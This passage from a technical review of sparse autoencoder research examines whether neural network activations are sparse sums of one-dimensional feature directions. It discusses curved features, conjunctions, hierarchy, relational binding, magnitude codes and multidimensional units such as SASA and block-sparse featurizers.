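A feature that is either on or off needs one latent, and more don't help. If all features are like this, an autoencoder with $N$ latents learns the $N$ most common ones. When frequency falls with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the part of the loss that extra latents can remove falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. Unlearned one-dimensional features can therefore produce a power law even if no feature is curved.

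Additional latents can keep reducing the loss on a curved feature because they tile it more finely. Suppose the loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents on the feature. One more latent on a curve with frequency $p$ then reduces the loss by about $p\,\beta\, n^{-(1+\beta)}$, while the first latent for a new on-off feature removes nearly all of that feature's loss. The best allocation makes these two reductions equal. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, most of the latents in a large dictionary go to common curves. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents in which only the most common feature was curved. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a much smaller $\beta$, only 3 million features received latents. The two reductions are equal at roughly this split when $\beta$ is 0.05.

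Nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real language model. Michaud and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ at about 0.5 to 0.7 from the firing rates of latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. This estimate looks mistaken, because the rates scaled as rank to the power of -0.57 and -0.74. In the theoretical model that power is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be negative and $\beta$ could not be smaller than $\alpha$. Firing rates are a weak guide in any case, because latents may not match features one to one.

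To estimate $\beta$, Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from artificial spheres. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Features in real models vary in strength too, so Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the best argument that curved features don't use up the latents of real autoencoders.

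The encoder may explain the difference. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when its input passes a fixed threshold. On a hollow sphere, where all vectors have the same length, that threshold picks out a small patch of directions. When lengths vary, the same threshold admits long vectors from a wide range of directions and no short ones, so covering the space with small patches works badly. TopK compares latents with one another instead of using a fixed threshold, so the result may not apply to it.

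Evidence from language models also suggests that curves take few latents. Haiku's character count took only ten. Michaud and colleagues looked for atoms almost identical to their nearest neighbour, which very fine tiling would produce. They found few in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and in the dictionary they checked closely, the neighbours were dead.

### Rare features, dense structure, curves or bad fitting?

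The explanations for the residual make different predictions about how it should behave.

| Source of the residual | Effect of a wider dictionary | Can a linear map predict it? | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare features not yet learned | Shrinks | Largely | None |
| Dense structure in many dimensions | Hardly shrinks | Largely | Sparsity |
| Curved features | Shrinks if the curves get more atoms | Mostly not | One-dimensionality |
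| Fitting error | May stay constant | Mostly not | None |

The linearly predictable share of the residual falls as dictionaries widen. The best explanation is that much of this share consists of rare features missing from the smaller dictionaries. This part of the residual therefore gives no reason to change the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions.

Dense structure certainly exists, but nobody has reliably measured how much of the residual it makes up. The estimate by Engels and colleagues depends on extrapolating to very wide dictionaries and on a linear map cleanly separating the parts of the residual.

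Curved features and fitting errors are hard to tell apart because both produce nonlinear error, which a linear map cannot predict. When twelve latents are placed around a circle and only one is active at a time, the best linear map predicts only 2.3% of the residual. The error from a curve should shrink as more latents are placed along it, but the nonlinear error in Gemma's middle layers stayed about the same as latents were added. Curvature could still be responsible if the new latents went to other features. Fitting error could explain the result without that assumption, and it is known to occur on artificial data where every feature is one-dimensional.

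The floor is therefore weak evidence against the assumption. A stronger test would be to train autoencoders of several widths on artificial one-dimensional features, using the same training budgets as Gemma Scope, and fit the same scaling law. If a similar floor appeared, Gemma's floor could be explained without curved or dense features. If the error kept falling towards zero, fitting error would be a less likely explanation for Gemma's floor.

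## Can a sum of independent features express combination, hierarchy and order?

A sparse sum of fixed directions can express combinations and hierarchies, and it can express order if a feature has a separate direction for each role. Dictionaries still misrepresent these structures, mainly because of the training objective and the encoder. Some representations are not sparse sums of fixed directions, but the clearest example comes from small recurrent networks, and nobody seems to have found the same kind in a language model.

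### Ten colours and ten shapes

Suppose a network represents ten colours and ten shapes with 20 perpendicular directions of length one, and every input shows one shape in one colour. The activation for a blue square is

$$x = v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}}$$

so the assumption holds exactly. A dictionary of parts needs 20 atoms. Two latents fire on each input, each with value 1, and the L1 cost is 2. A dictionary of conjunctions needs 100 atoms, one for each pair. Its atom for blue squares is $(v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$, and the matching latent fires alone with value $\sqrt{2}$, at a cost of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the penalty favours the conjunctions. TopK and penalties on the number of active latents favour them too.

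A single ReLU latent can detect a blue square perfectly, so the encoder doesn't cause the failure. The latent adds the dot products for "blue" and "square" and subtracts a threshold equal to the value either part produces alone, so it is active only when both are present. The failure can occur even when colour and shape are completely independent, whereas absorption requires one feature to imply another.

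The result changes somewhat if colour and shape vary in strength. If blue has strength 1 and square has strength 0.5, the "blue square" atom alone leaves a squared error of 0.125. Adding the "blue" atom makes the reconstruction exact, with an L1 penalty of 1.21, compared with 1.5 for the parts alone. The L1 penalty therefore still favours the conjunction, but a penalty on the number of active latents no longer favours it, since both versions use two.

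Conjunctions also compete for latents with features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet. Suppose a dictionary has the 20 part latents and one to spare, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Using the spare latent for blue squares lowers the loss by about 0.06 whenever one appears, while using it for a missing feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by about 0.9 whenever that feature appears. The conjunction lowers the average loss more if it is more than about 16 times as common as the missing feature. Feature frequencies in language probably vary by much more than that, so a wide dictionary should contain both common conjunctions and rare features.

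Anders and colleagues found in 2024 that sparse autoencoders learn composed features in toy models. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the network itself represents the combinations. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers trained on sequences from artificial processes with several hidden parts. A network could represent the joint state of all the parts or give each part its own subspace. With three parts of ten states each, it would track either 1,000 joint states or 30 separate ones. The transformers learned separate subspaces when the parts were conditionally independent. When the parts were not independent, the transformers still favoured separate subspaces early in training, even though this made their predictions less accurate. So on this data, transformers tend to keep the parts separate where a sparsity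 penalty would combine them.

### Taking atoms apart

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for both kinds of latent in real dictionaries. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding latents like these usually improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction. One responded to the phrase "make sure", which the smaller dictionary had missed. Adding latents that had a close match usually made the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then counted the same information twice. Some of these resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a conjunction would.

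Leask and colleagues took such atoms apart by training a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of one dictionary instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four for each atom. It split an atom for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latents for a rugby atom included ones for sport, Ireland and words starting with R. A language model given only the descriptions of an atom's components picked the right atom from five options 73% of the time.

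The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the atoms. If the atoms were random directions, the best four of 2,304 other random directions would explain only about 5%, so the atoms clearly share structure. But that doesn't show that GPT-2 builds Einstein out of "scientist" and "German". There are at least three ways for those directions to get into the atom:

- The sparsity penalty may have merged separate features that often occur together.
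- The atom may have absorbed more general features. "Einstein" always starts with E, so absorption alone would explain that component.
- GPT-2 may have a separate Einstein feature whose direction overlaps with those of related features, as Prieto and colleagues found for months and seasonal words.

In the third case the atom is correct, and the meta-SAE has found similarities between features rather than parts of a single feature. The 45% that it leaves unexplained could also matter. Facts about Einstein don't follow from facts about German scientists in general, so a model presumably needs something specific to him to recall them. One could test this by replacing only the unexplained part of the Einstein atom with the corresponding part for another German physicist, and checking whether the model recalls facts about that physicist.

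Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible units. The evidence supports this for the autoencoders they studied, none of which were very large. It doesn't show whether the network has such units, because the sparsity penalty would obscure them in a wide dictionary even if they existed.

### Hierarchy and choosing atoms one at a time

A sparse sum can easily express a hierarchy, because its features don't have to be statistically independent. A labrador can activate both "dog" and "labrador". *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) examines whether autoencoders can recover such features when parent features are perpendicular to their children but siblings may overlap. This arrangement comes from earlier measurements on language models, which are weak evidence for it because even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space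 with many dimensions (Lee, Canby et al., 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*).

Costa and colleagues replaced the one-pass encoder with matching pursuit, which was also one of the designs on SynthSAEBench. Starting with the whole activation as the remainder $r$, it repeatedly finds the atom $a_j$ that has the largest dot product with $r$, adds that value to latent $j$, and updates the remainder:

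$$r \leftarrow r - (a_j \cdot r)\, a_j$$

For example, take the atoms "dog" $= (1, 0, 0)$, "wolf" $= (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and "running" $= (0, 0, 1)$, and an activation $(2, 0, 1)$ for a running dog. The activation's dot products with the three atoms are 2, 1.6 and 1. If an encoder computes these once and keeps the two largest, it selects "dog" and "wolf" and misses "running". Matching pursuit selects "dog" first and subtracts its contribution, $(2, 0, 0)$, which leaves $(0, 0, 1)$. The dot product with "wolf" is now zero, so it selects "running" next and reconstructs the activation exactly.

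Costa and colleagues tested autoencoders on 20 concepts in 20 dimensions. Eleven were parents, and three of those had three children each. Standard and BatchTopK autoencoders absorbed parents into children. The Matryoshka design sometimes avoided this, but it made sibling atoms point away from each other. Matching pursuit exactly recovered every direction when the siblings were perpendicular or had a cosine similarity of 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered them only partially, and at 0.9 it separated parents from children but lost the similarity between siblings.

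Each atom was still a single direction and the decoder still added them up, so the better result didn't require a new assumption about features. This suggests that the encoder caused the other designs' failures, but the comparison also changed the sparsity pressure. Costa and colleagues held the other designs to an average of 1.36 active latents, the true figure, whereas matching pursuit could keep adding latents until the remainder was small, so absorption offered less benefit. Matching pursuit also would not prevent a single latent from representing a conjunction. Suppose the dictionary contains "blue", "square" and "blue square", and the features blue and square are orthogonal with unit strength. Given a blue square, matching pursuit chooses "blue square" first, because the input's inner product with that direction is 1.41, compared with 1 for each of the others.

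The test also had no superposition, because it had as many dimensions as concepts. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data, which had more features than dimensions, matching pursuit reconstructed well without recovering the true features. Costa and colleagues also report that it reconstructs the activations of several image models better, but this is therefore weak evidence that it finds those models' features.

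A result on CLIP, which places images and captions in one space, is more suggestive. In ordinary sparse autoencoders, most latents responded almost only to images or almost only to text, while many latents in matching-pursuit autoencoders responded to both. Costa and colleagues think the first encoding steps remove whatever marks an input as an image or a caption, which makes the shared content easier to find. That would be an advantage of encoding in several steps, but there is no list of CLIP's true features to check it against.

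### Stored linearly, but not readable linearly

A one-pass encoder could have handled the running dog if its rows had differed from its atoms. The row $(1, -1.33, 0)$ gives 1 for "dog" and 0 for "wolf", and the row $(0, 1.67, 0)$ does the opposite. Garg and colleagues show how far this remedy can go. In their terms, features that are linearly represented, as a sum of directions, are also linearly accessible if each feature's value $z_i$ has a readout vector $b_i$ such that

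$$|\,b_i \cdot x - z_i\,| < \epsilon$$

for every input with at most $k$ active features. For this to work, a feature's readout vector must be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' directions. The directions themselves can be almost parallel, and a feature's readout vector can be almost perpendicular to its own direction. An encoder row that looks nothing like its atom is therefore not necessarily a fault.

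Features can be represented linearly and still not be accurately readable by a linear readout, because small overlaps between their directions add up. If $k$ other features are active and each disturbs a readout by up to $\mu$, the total error can reach $k\mu$, so keeping it within $\epsilon$ requires $\mu$ to be about $\epsilon/k$. Fitting $m$ directions into a space with overlaps below $\mu$ takes on the order of $\log m / \mu^2$ dimensions, which is $k^2 \log m / \epsilon^2$ when $\mu = \epsilon/k$.

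Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement does much better. With too few dimensions, some readout vector overlaps noticeably with at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates $k$ of these features causes a readout error of more than $\epsilon$. Adding an offset and a cut-off to the linear readout, as a ReLU latent does, hardly helps.

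The theorem doesn't show how often encoders fail for this reason, because it covers every possible combination of $k$ features, including the worst, and typical combinations interfere less. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments, the dictionary was a bigger problem than the encoder.

### Who bit whom

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three words. If an activation were just the sum of the features "dog", "bites" and "man", it would be identical for both sentences, and no encoder could recover the difference. A blue square next to a red circle would likewise have the same sum as a red square next to a blue circle, because both scenes contain the features "blue", "red", "square" and "circle".

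Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey ways in which a network could keep such relations. The simplest is to give each role its own matrix. If $x$ is the one who bites and $y$ the one who is bitten, the network stores

$$r = Ax + By$$

Let "dog" be $(1, 0)$ and "man" be $(0, 1)$. Suppose $A$ writes its input into the first two of four coordinates and $B$ into the last two. Then "dog bites man" becomes $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ and "man bites dog" becomes $(0, 1, 1, 0)$. With more features, the two sets of directions could overlap in superposition.

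This code is still a sparse sum of fixed directions. It has one direction for "dog as biter" and another for "dog as bitten", so a good dictionary would have an atom for each. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. The dictionary wouldn't record that the two atoms stand for the same animal, because that information is in the matrices. Someone reading the dictionary might therefore mistake the pair for ordinary feature splitting.

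Echo features could also make steering unreliable. Suppose each token's activation contains its own features plus a transformed copy of the previous token's. Toxicity would then have two directions, and a probe might find the direction that best predicts toxic text while the other has more influence on the next word. This example is hypothetical, but Wattenberg and Viégas point to several studies in which the best direction for prediction was not the best for steering. If echo features are common, a single linear map should turn many dictionary atoms into their duplicates, and researchers could check whether it does.

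A network could instead multiply features together. In a tensor product code, every pair of features has its own direction, so 1,000 features give a million possible pairs. Latents for conjunctions would then correctly reflect how the network represents them, but many pairs would be too rare for a dictionary to learn. Evidence for such codes in trained networks is mixed. Leask and colleagues' results count against a pure tensor product code in GPT-2. In such a code, if the directions for "square" and "circle" are perpendicular, so are the directions for "blue square" and "blue circle", and a meta-SAE would find no shared "blue" component. The components that their meta-SAE found for Einstein and rugby look much more like parts of a sum.

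Language models can also store a relation across several tokens. Feng and Steinhardt reported that some models seem to attach matching identifiers to tokens that belong together. In "Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome", the vectors for Alice and Paris would have nearly the same component in a particular subspace, and those for Bob and Rome would share a different one. The identifiers only need to be far enough apart to distinguish the pairs within one text, so they could be effectively random from one text to the next. A dictionary would then have no recurring direction to learn.

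An identifier still adds to the rest of the activation. But it probably takes several nonzero numbers on every token that carries one, and none of those numbers has a meaning on its own. That conflicts with sparsity and with the hope that each latent has a fixed meaning. Sun and colleagues found dense latents in Gemma whose meaning seemed to change between texts. These would fit this description, although nobody has shown that they are identifiers.

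### When the length of a vector changes its meaning

A failed linear probe doesn't prove that a representation is nonlinear, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues give the example of a network trained on Othello moves. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%, so the network did represent the board linearly, but by player rather than by colour.

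In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a code that is nonlinear in a stricter sense. They trained gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps everything in a single vector, to repeat up to nine random symbols from a set of 30. In the smallest networks, each symbol had roughly the same direction wherever it occurred, and the magnitude along that direction encoded the symbol's position.

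A simplified version has two symbols, $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, with a scale of 1 for the first position and 0.1 for the second:

| Sequence | Stored vector |
|---|---|
| $bb$ | $(0, 1.1)$ |
| $ba$ | $(0.1, 1)$ |
| $ab$ | $(1, 0.1)$ |
| $aa$ | $(1.1, 0)$ |

The four points lie on a straight line, in the order shown. The second symbol alternates along the line, so no linear probe with a cut-off can read it. The network has to identify the first symbol, subtract it and then read the second from what is left, which Csordás and colleagues compare to peeling an onion.

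A sparse autoencoder trained on these vectors would show no obvious fault, because two atoms, $a$ and $b$, reconstruct all four sequences exactly. But the latent for $a$ would mean "in second place" at 0.1, "in first place" at 1 and "in both" at 1.1, so the direction would not have a single meaning and the latent's value would not measure how strongly one feature is present.

To find out which code each network used, Csordás and colleagues tried three ways of replacing symbols in the stored sequence. The table shows how often the network then repeated the edited sequence correctly.

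| Units in the network | Separate subspace for each position | Separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | Same direction, rescaled by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The rescaling edit works even in large networks that have a subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network depends on magnitude. The evidence for magnitude is stronger in the small networks, where both linear edits failed. Probes designed to read the whole sequence at once, including a nonlinear one, also failed on these networks, while probes that removed each symbol before reading the next succeeded. The small networks probably differ from the large ones because they have too few dimensions. A separate direction for every symbol in every position would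 take 270 directions, and the small networks had 48 or 64 dimensions.

Csordás and colleagues suspected that transformers might learn similar codes but didn't test any transformers. Lee and colleagues' 2026 survey lists such codes only for recurrent networks, and its counterexamples from transformers are mostly circles and spirals. Transformers also have less need for these codes because they can attend to earlier tokens instead of storing a whole sequence in one vector.

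Transformers also rescale activations to a standard length before most steps, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes as a possible incentive to use directions. This argument is limited because rescaling a whole vector preserves the ratios within it, so the vectors for $ab$ and $ba$ would remain different.

The closest evidence from transformers concerns the length of whole activations. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) changed either the length or the direction of activations in the middle layers of Pythia 410M, moving them the same distance in both cases. At one setting, changing the length reduced accuracy on subject-verb agreement by 20.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for changing the direction. Changing the direction harmed next-word prediction over five times as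 much as changing the length did. Length therefore affects Pythia's performance, although the pattern was different in models that use another kind of rescaling. But Vardhan and Teja scaled all the features in an activation together, so they didn't test whether one direction has different meanings at different strengths.

### Objective, encoder or assumption?

| Structure | Is it a sparse sum of fixed directions? | Main source of the failure |
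|---|---|---|
| Combinations of independent parts | Yes | Objective |
| Hierarchy | Yes | Objective, and probably the encoder |
| Features stored too tightly for a linear readout | Yes | Encoder |
| Order, with a direction for each role | Yes | None, but the list of atoms doesn't show which are duplicates |
| Relations marked by identifiers | Only partly | Assumption of sparsity |
| Position stored as magnitude | As arithmetic only | Assumption that a direction has one meaning |

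Identifiers are the more important of the two cases against the assumption, because the evidence for them comes from language models. Their effect on dictionaries is still a conjecture, which Wattenberg and Viégas proposed testing by training dictionaries on artificial activations built with each binding mechanism. If these dictionaries recovered role directions but left identifiers in the residual, researchers would know what to look for in a language model's residual.

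## Do the failures shrink when a unit may have more than one dimension?

Splitting decreases when each unit of a dictionary is a group of atoms, because one group can often represent a curve that an ordinary sparse autoencoder would split among several atoms. But training still splits some curves between groups, and in GPT-2 the groups reconstruct activations less accurately than single atoms do with the same number of active coordinates. It isn't known whether using groups makes separate training runs learn more similar dictionaries.

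### What an encoder assumes

Changing the atoms is not the only way to change what a dictionary assumes, because the encoder already contains a guess about the shape of concepts. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe an encoder as a linear map followed by a projection, which replaces the map's output $v$ with the nearest point in an allowed set $S$:

$$z = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \|\pi - v\|^2$$

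For ReLU, $S$ contains every vector without negative entries. For TopK, the vectors in $S$ must also have at most $k$ nonzero entries. If $v = (3, -1, 2)$, ReLU returns $(3, 0, 2)$ and TopK with $k = 1$ returns $(3, 0, 0)$.

The projection determines which activations a latent can detect. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK latent fires when its pre-activation is among the k largest, so it can isolate concepts that differ in direction. But TopK uses the same number of latents on every input, regardless of how many dimensions the input's concepts have.

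Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, no straight line could separate some of the clusters from the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU latents detected separable clusters perfectly, but their F1 scores never exceeded 0.5 for inseparable ones. In a 128-dimensional space, each cluster had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension.

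They then designed an encoder, SpaDE, to handle both cases. It measures the squared distance from the activation to a learned point $W_i$ for each latent, multiplies the distances by $-\lambda$, and projects the result onto the non-negative vectors that sum to 1:

$$z = \text{Sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\, d(x, W)\big), \qquad d_i = \|x - W_i\|^2$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and squared distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 2, the latents are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the second squared distance is 1.5 instead, they are 1, 0 and 0. The number of active latents therefore depends on the input. SpaDE detected both kinds of cluster perfectly. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, its best latents matched ten image classes better than the other designs' best latents did, and they scored perfectly on a few classes, such as French horns.

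SpaDE's decoder still adds up fixed directions, each multiplied by one number, so changing the encoder can fix a failure that seems to come from the atoms. But the new encoder relies on the assumption that concepts are far apart in Euclidean distance. Design and assumption are therefore hard to separate, since choosing a nonlinearity means making a claim about the network.

SpaDE's assumption is poorly suited to features that add. Suppose two concepts have learned points at $(5, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$. An activation that contains both concepts, $(5, 5)$, and one that contains neither, $(0, 0)$, are each at a distance of 5 from both points, so these distances can't distinguish them. Hindupur and colleagues tested only concepts that exclude one another, so their results don't show how well SpaDE would handle superposition.

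### Groups of atoms

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose SASA, which selects groups of atoms instead of single atoms. It divides the dictionary into $K$ groups of $r$ atoms. For each group, the encoder computes a vector of $r$ numbers, $p_k = E_k x$, whose entries may be negative. It keeps the $s$ groups with the longest $p_k$ and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then sums the contributions $D_k p_k$.

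A group of two atoms can represent a whole circle. As the angle changes, the group's two coordinates change but the length of $p_k$ stays the same, so the group stays on. Sparsity applies only to the choice of groups, so a group can freely use all its coordinates at once.

The width $r$ is the same for every group, so it only sets an upper limit on a group's dimension. To let groups use fewer dimensions, Dalili and Mahdavi add a penalty to the reconstruction error:

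$$\lambda \sum_k \|D_k E_k\|_*$$

The matrix $D_k E_k$ turns an activation into the group's contribution. The penalty is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. If a direction improves the reconstruction by less than it adds to the penalty, its singular value shrinks towards zero.

The penalty works only in part. In a test on artificial features with one to eight dimensions, using groups of width ten, it lowered the average effective rank of groups that matched one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2. For eight-dimensional features, the rank fell from 8.1 to 7.9. A group that uses four dimensions may therefore represent a single direction, so its rank is a poor measure of the feature's true dimension.

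### When do ordinary atoms need to split?

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that splitting is unavoidable if too few latents may fire. Suppose a feature of length $t$ fills part of a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and at most $k$ latents, fewer than $d$, may be active for it. The number of atoms needed to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ then grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

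For a six-dimensional feature and one active latent, the bound grows 32-fold each time the allowed error halves. With three active latents, it only doubles. With six active latents, a basis of six atoms reconstructs every point exactly if latents can be negative, and the bound no longer applies.

They also prove that an L1 penalty favours extra atoms even when a basis is available, as the earlier calculation for a circle suggested. By contrast, every solution with the lowest SASA loss puts the feature in a single group. That proof covers only one feature, with points spread evenly over a sphere. It doesn't show that training finds such a solution when many features are added together.

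Neither proof shows that TopK must split a feature when it has enough active latents, and in one of Dalili and Mahdavi's experiments it didn't. Each activation was the sum of four features, drawn from 256 features with up to 16 dimensions each. With 64 active latents, TopK used about two atoms per dimension, one for each end of each axis: 8.1 atoms for a four-dimensional feature and 31.8 for a 16-dimensional one. With 32 active latents, the four-dimensional features still took eight atoms, but the 16-dimensional ones took 647, and the variance explained for them fell from 93% to 47%. Too few active latents can therefore cause the same splitting as a wrong assumption about the atoms.

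However, an autoencoder can have enough active latents and still not find a compact solution. In another experiment, Dalili and Mahdavi embedded a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions. TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders with four active latents tiled all three shapes, using different latents for different regions, even though four are enough to reconstruct each shape from a small fixed set of atoms. A single SASA group of width four responded across each whole shape.

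### GPT-2 at equal cost

On GPT-2 small, Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. All had 24,576 atoms and were trained on the same 300 million tokens. The ordinary designs had 120 active latents per token, and SASA had 20 active groups of six, which is also 120 numbers.

SASA had less absorption. On the first-letter test, other latents took over an average share of 11.3%, compared with 21.7% for TopK, the best of the ordinary designs. On a similar test with ten families of words, such as weekdays, countries and colours, the share was 23.9%, compared with 46.4% for the Matryoshka design. A classifier limited to six atoms' worth of coordinates identified the member of a family, such as which weekday, with 86.2% accuracy for SASA and 68.9% for BatchTopK.

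However, SASA's reconstructions were worse. On a scale where 100% means that using the reconstruction leaves GPT-2's prediction loss unchanged and 0% means that it raises the loss as much as replacing the activation with zeros, SASA scored 98.7% and the others 99.6 or 99.7%, so SASA raised the loss three to four times as much. Automatic descriptions were also slightly less accurate for groups.

With 120 active numbers each, the designs were equally sparse but differed in reconstruction quality. Dalili and Mahdavi also trained autoencoders with 12,288 atoms at several levels of sparsity, which lets us compare the designs at similar reconstruction quality.

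| | TopK, L0 of 60 | SASA, L0 of 60 | SASA, L0 of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality preserved | 99.2% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| First-letter absorption, average share | 11.0% | 15.9% | 14.8% |
| First-letter absorption, complete cases | 17.0% | 14.5% | 7.2% |
| Word-family absorption, average share | 43.4% | 5.5% | 36.6% |
| Identifying the family member | 66.1% | 77.7% | 68.0% |

SASA needs about four times as many active numbers as TopK to match its reconstruction, and at that point it has lost most of its advantage on word families. It still has far fewer complete cases of first-letter absorption, but TopK's rate also falls as L0 rises, reaching 11.1% at an L0 of 240.

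The absorption scores also depend on what counts as a unit. The word-family test counts a single latent as silent when its one value is zero, but a group as silent only when its whole contribution is zero. This is a reasonable way to score groups, but it makes them less likely to count as silent. The Matryoshka design had the highest first-letter absorption at an L0 of 120, even though Bussmann and colleagues had found that it nearly eliminated absorption, so the settings may not have suited this baseline.

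Results on the larger model Mistral 7B look better. SASA preserved predictions slightly better than a published autoencoder, 95.1% against 94.1%, with half as many atoms and 80 active numbers instead of 285. It also reduced first-letter absorption from 66.1% to 25.9%. But the published autoencoder used the older design with an L1 penalty, so some of the gain may come from replacing that penalty with a fixed limit on activity.

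### Groups can split and merge features too

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, developed a similar method at Goodfire for image models, the block-sparse featurizer. In their main version, the atoms within a block are at right angles to each other and the encoder is the transpose of the decoder. They tested the method on artificial sums of lines and curved manifolds. On average, the best block for each feature explained 93 to 97% of that feature's contribution, depending on the version, compared with 53% for ordinary TopK.

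This comparison favours blocks, since no single atom could reconstruct a circle. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, made it fairer by giving an ordinary autoencoder as many parameters as the block version and grouping its atoms after training. On their artificial data, the average share of variance explained was 0.36 for single atoms, 0.65 for grouped atoms and 0.77 for blocks, so grouping closed about 70% of the gap between single atoms and blocks. When some concepts tended to occur together, the share for grouped atoms fell to 0.59, probably because grouping atoms that fire together can combine separate concepts. The share for blocks stayed at 0.77.

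Jerpelea and Ananthram tested blocks under nearly ideal conditions: 256 blocks for 128 features, enough dimensions in each block for any feature, and the right number of active blocks. Some curved features still split, nearly always between two blocks. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one of ten runs, so the splits were not due to a limit on what a block could represent. Using 128 blocks didn't help, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four caused every feature to split.

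The data were built to satisfy the multidimensional assumption, so this splitting is a fault of training or selection. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that two blocks often begin to learn the same feature at about the same time and then specialise in nearly perpendicular parts of it. They added a rule that stops overlapping blocks from firing together, which raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90% on the data with correlated concepts.

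A block with spare dimensions can also combine unrelated features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three one-dimensional features in one three-dimensional block. They calculated that a mixture of one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks could reach a lower loss if each feature went to a suitable block, but none of the four selection methods they tried achieved this. The blocks they trained on two image models, DINOv3 and CLIP, still split most features, so they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see a clear effect on a concept.

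There is little evidence on whether multidimensional units reduce disagreement between runs. Blocks from two of the ten runs mostly fired on the same inputs, except where features had split, but Jerpelea and Ananthram didn't run the same test on ordinary autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the space that the unstable atoms share in GPT-2. It is so large that groups of six atoms could divide it in many different ways, so there is no strong reason to expect groups from different runs to agree.

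*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses objects in images to guide the learning of groups, and one of its groups responded to baseball gloves across six images. Guidance may make groups easier to interpret, but it adds information from outside the model, so the groups are weaker evidence about how the model divides up its activations.

### Counting the bits

Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction always improves as blocks get wider, so it can't show which width is best. They instead counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. The count covers the bits that name the active blocks, give their coordinates, and correct the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary.

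Grouping atoms into blocks reduces the number of bits needed to specify which atoms are active. Specifying 64 active atoms out of 32,768 takes about 660 bits. If the same atoms form 8,192 blocks of four, specifying 16 active blocks takes about 160 bits, though there are still 64 coordinates to send. The saving is worthwhile only if the atoms in a block are often needed together. Otherwise, many of the coordinates are wasted or the error grows.

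On DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single atoms at every dictionary width and level of sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions were usually best. When Fel and colleagues allowed blocks of up to 16 dimensions, the average block used only about three. Because description length includes every coordinate, these shorter descriptions are the fairest evidence that larger units describe some activations better.

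But naming two one-dimensional features as a pair would also shorten the description if they often occur together. A shorter description therefore shows that certain directions tend to be active together, but not whether they form one feature. Moreover, the result comes from images, and Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be a poor match for language.

### Curved detectors, local regions and time

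A bilinear autoencoder replaces a latent's linear response with products of linear responses. For a circle in the plane of two perpendicular directions $v_1$ and $v_2$, the quantity

$$(v_1 \cdot x)^2 + (v_2 \cdot x)^2$$

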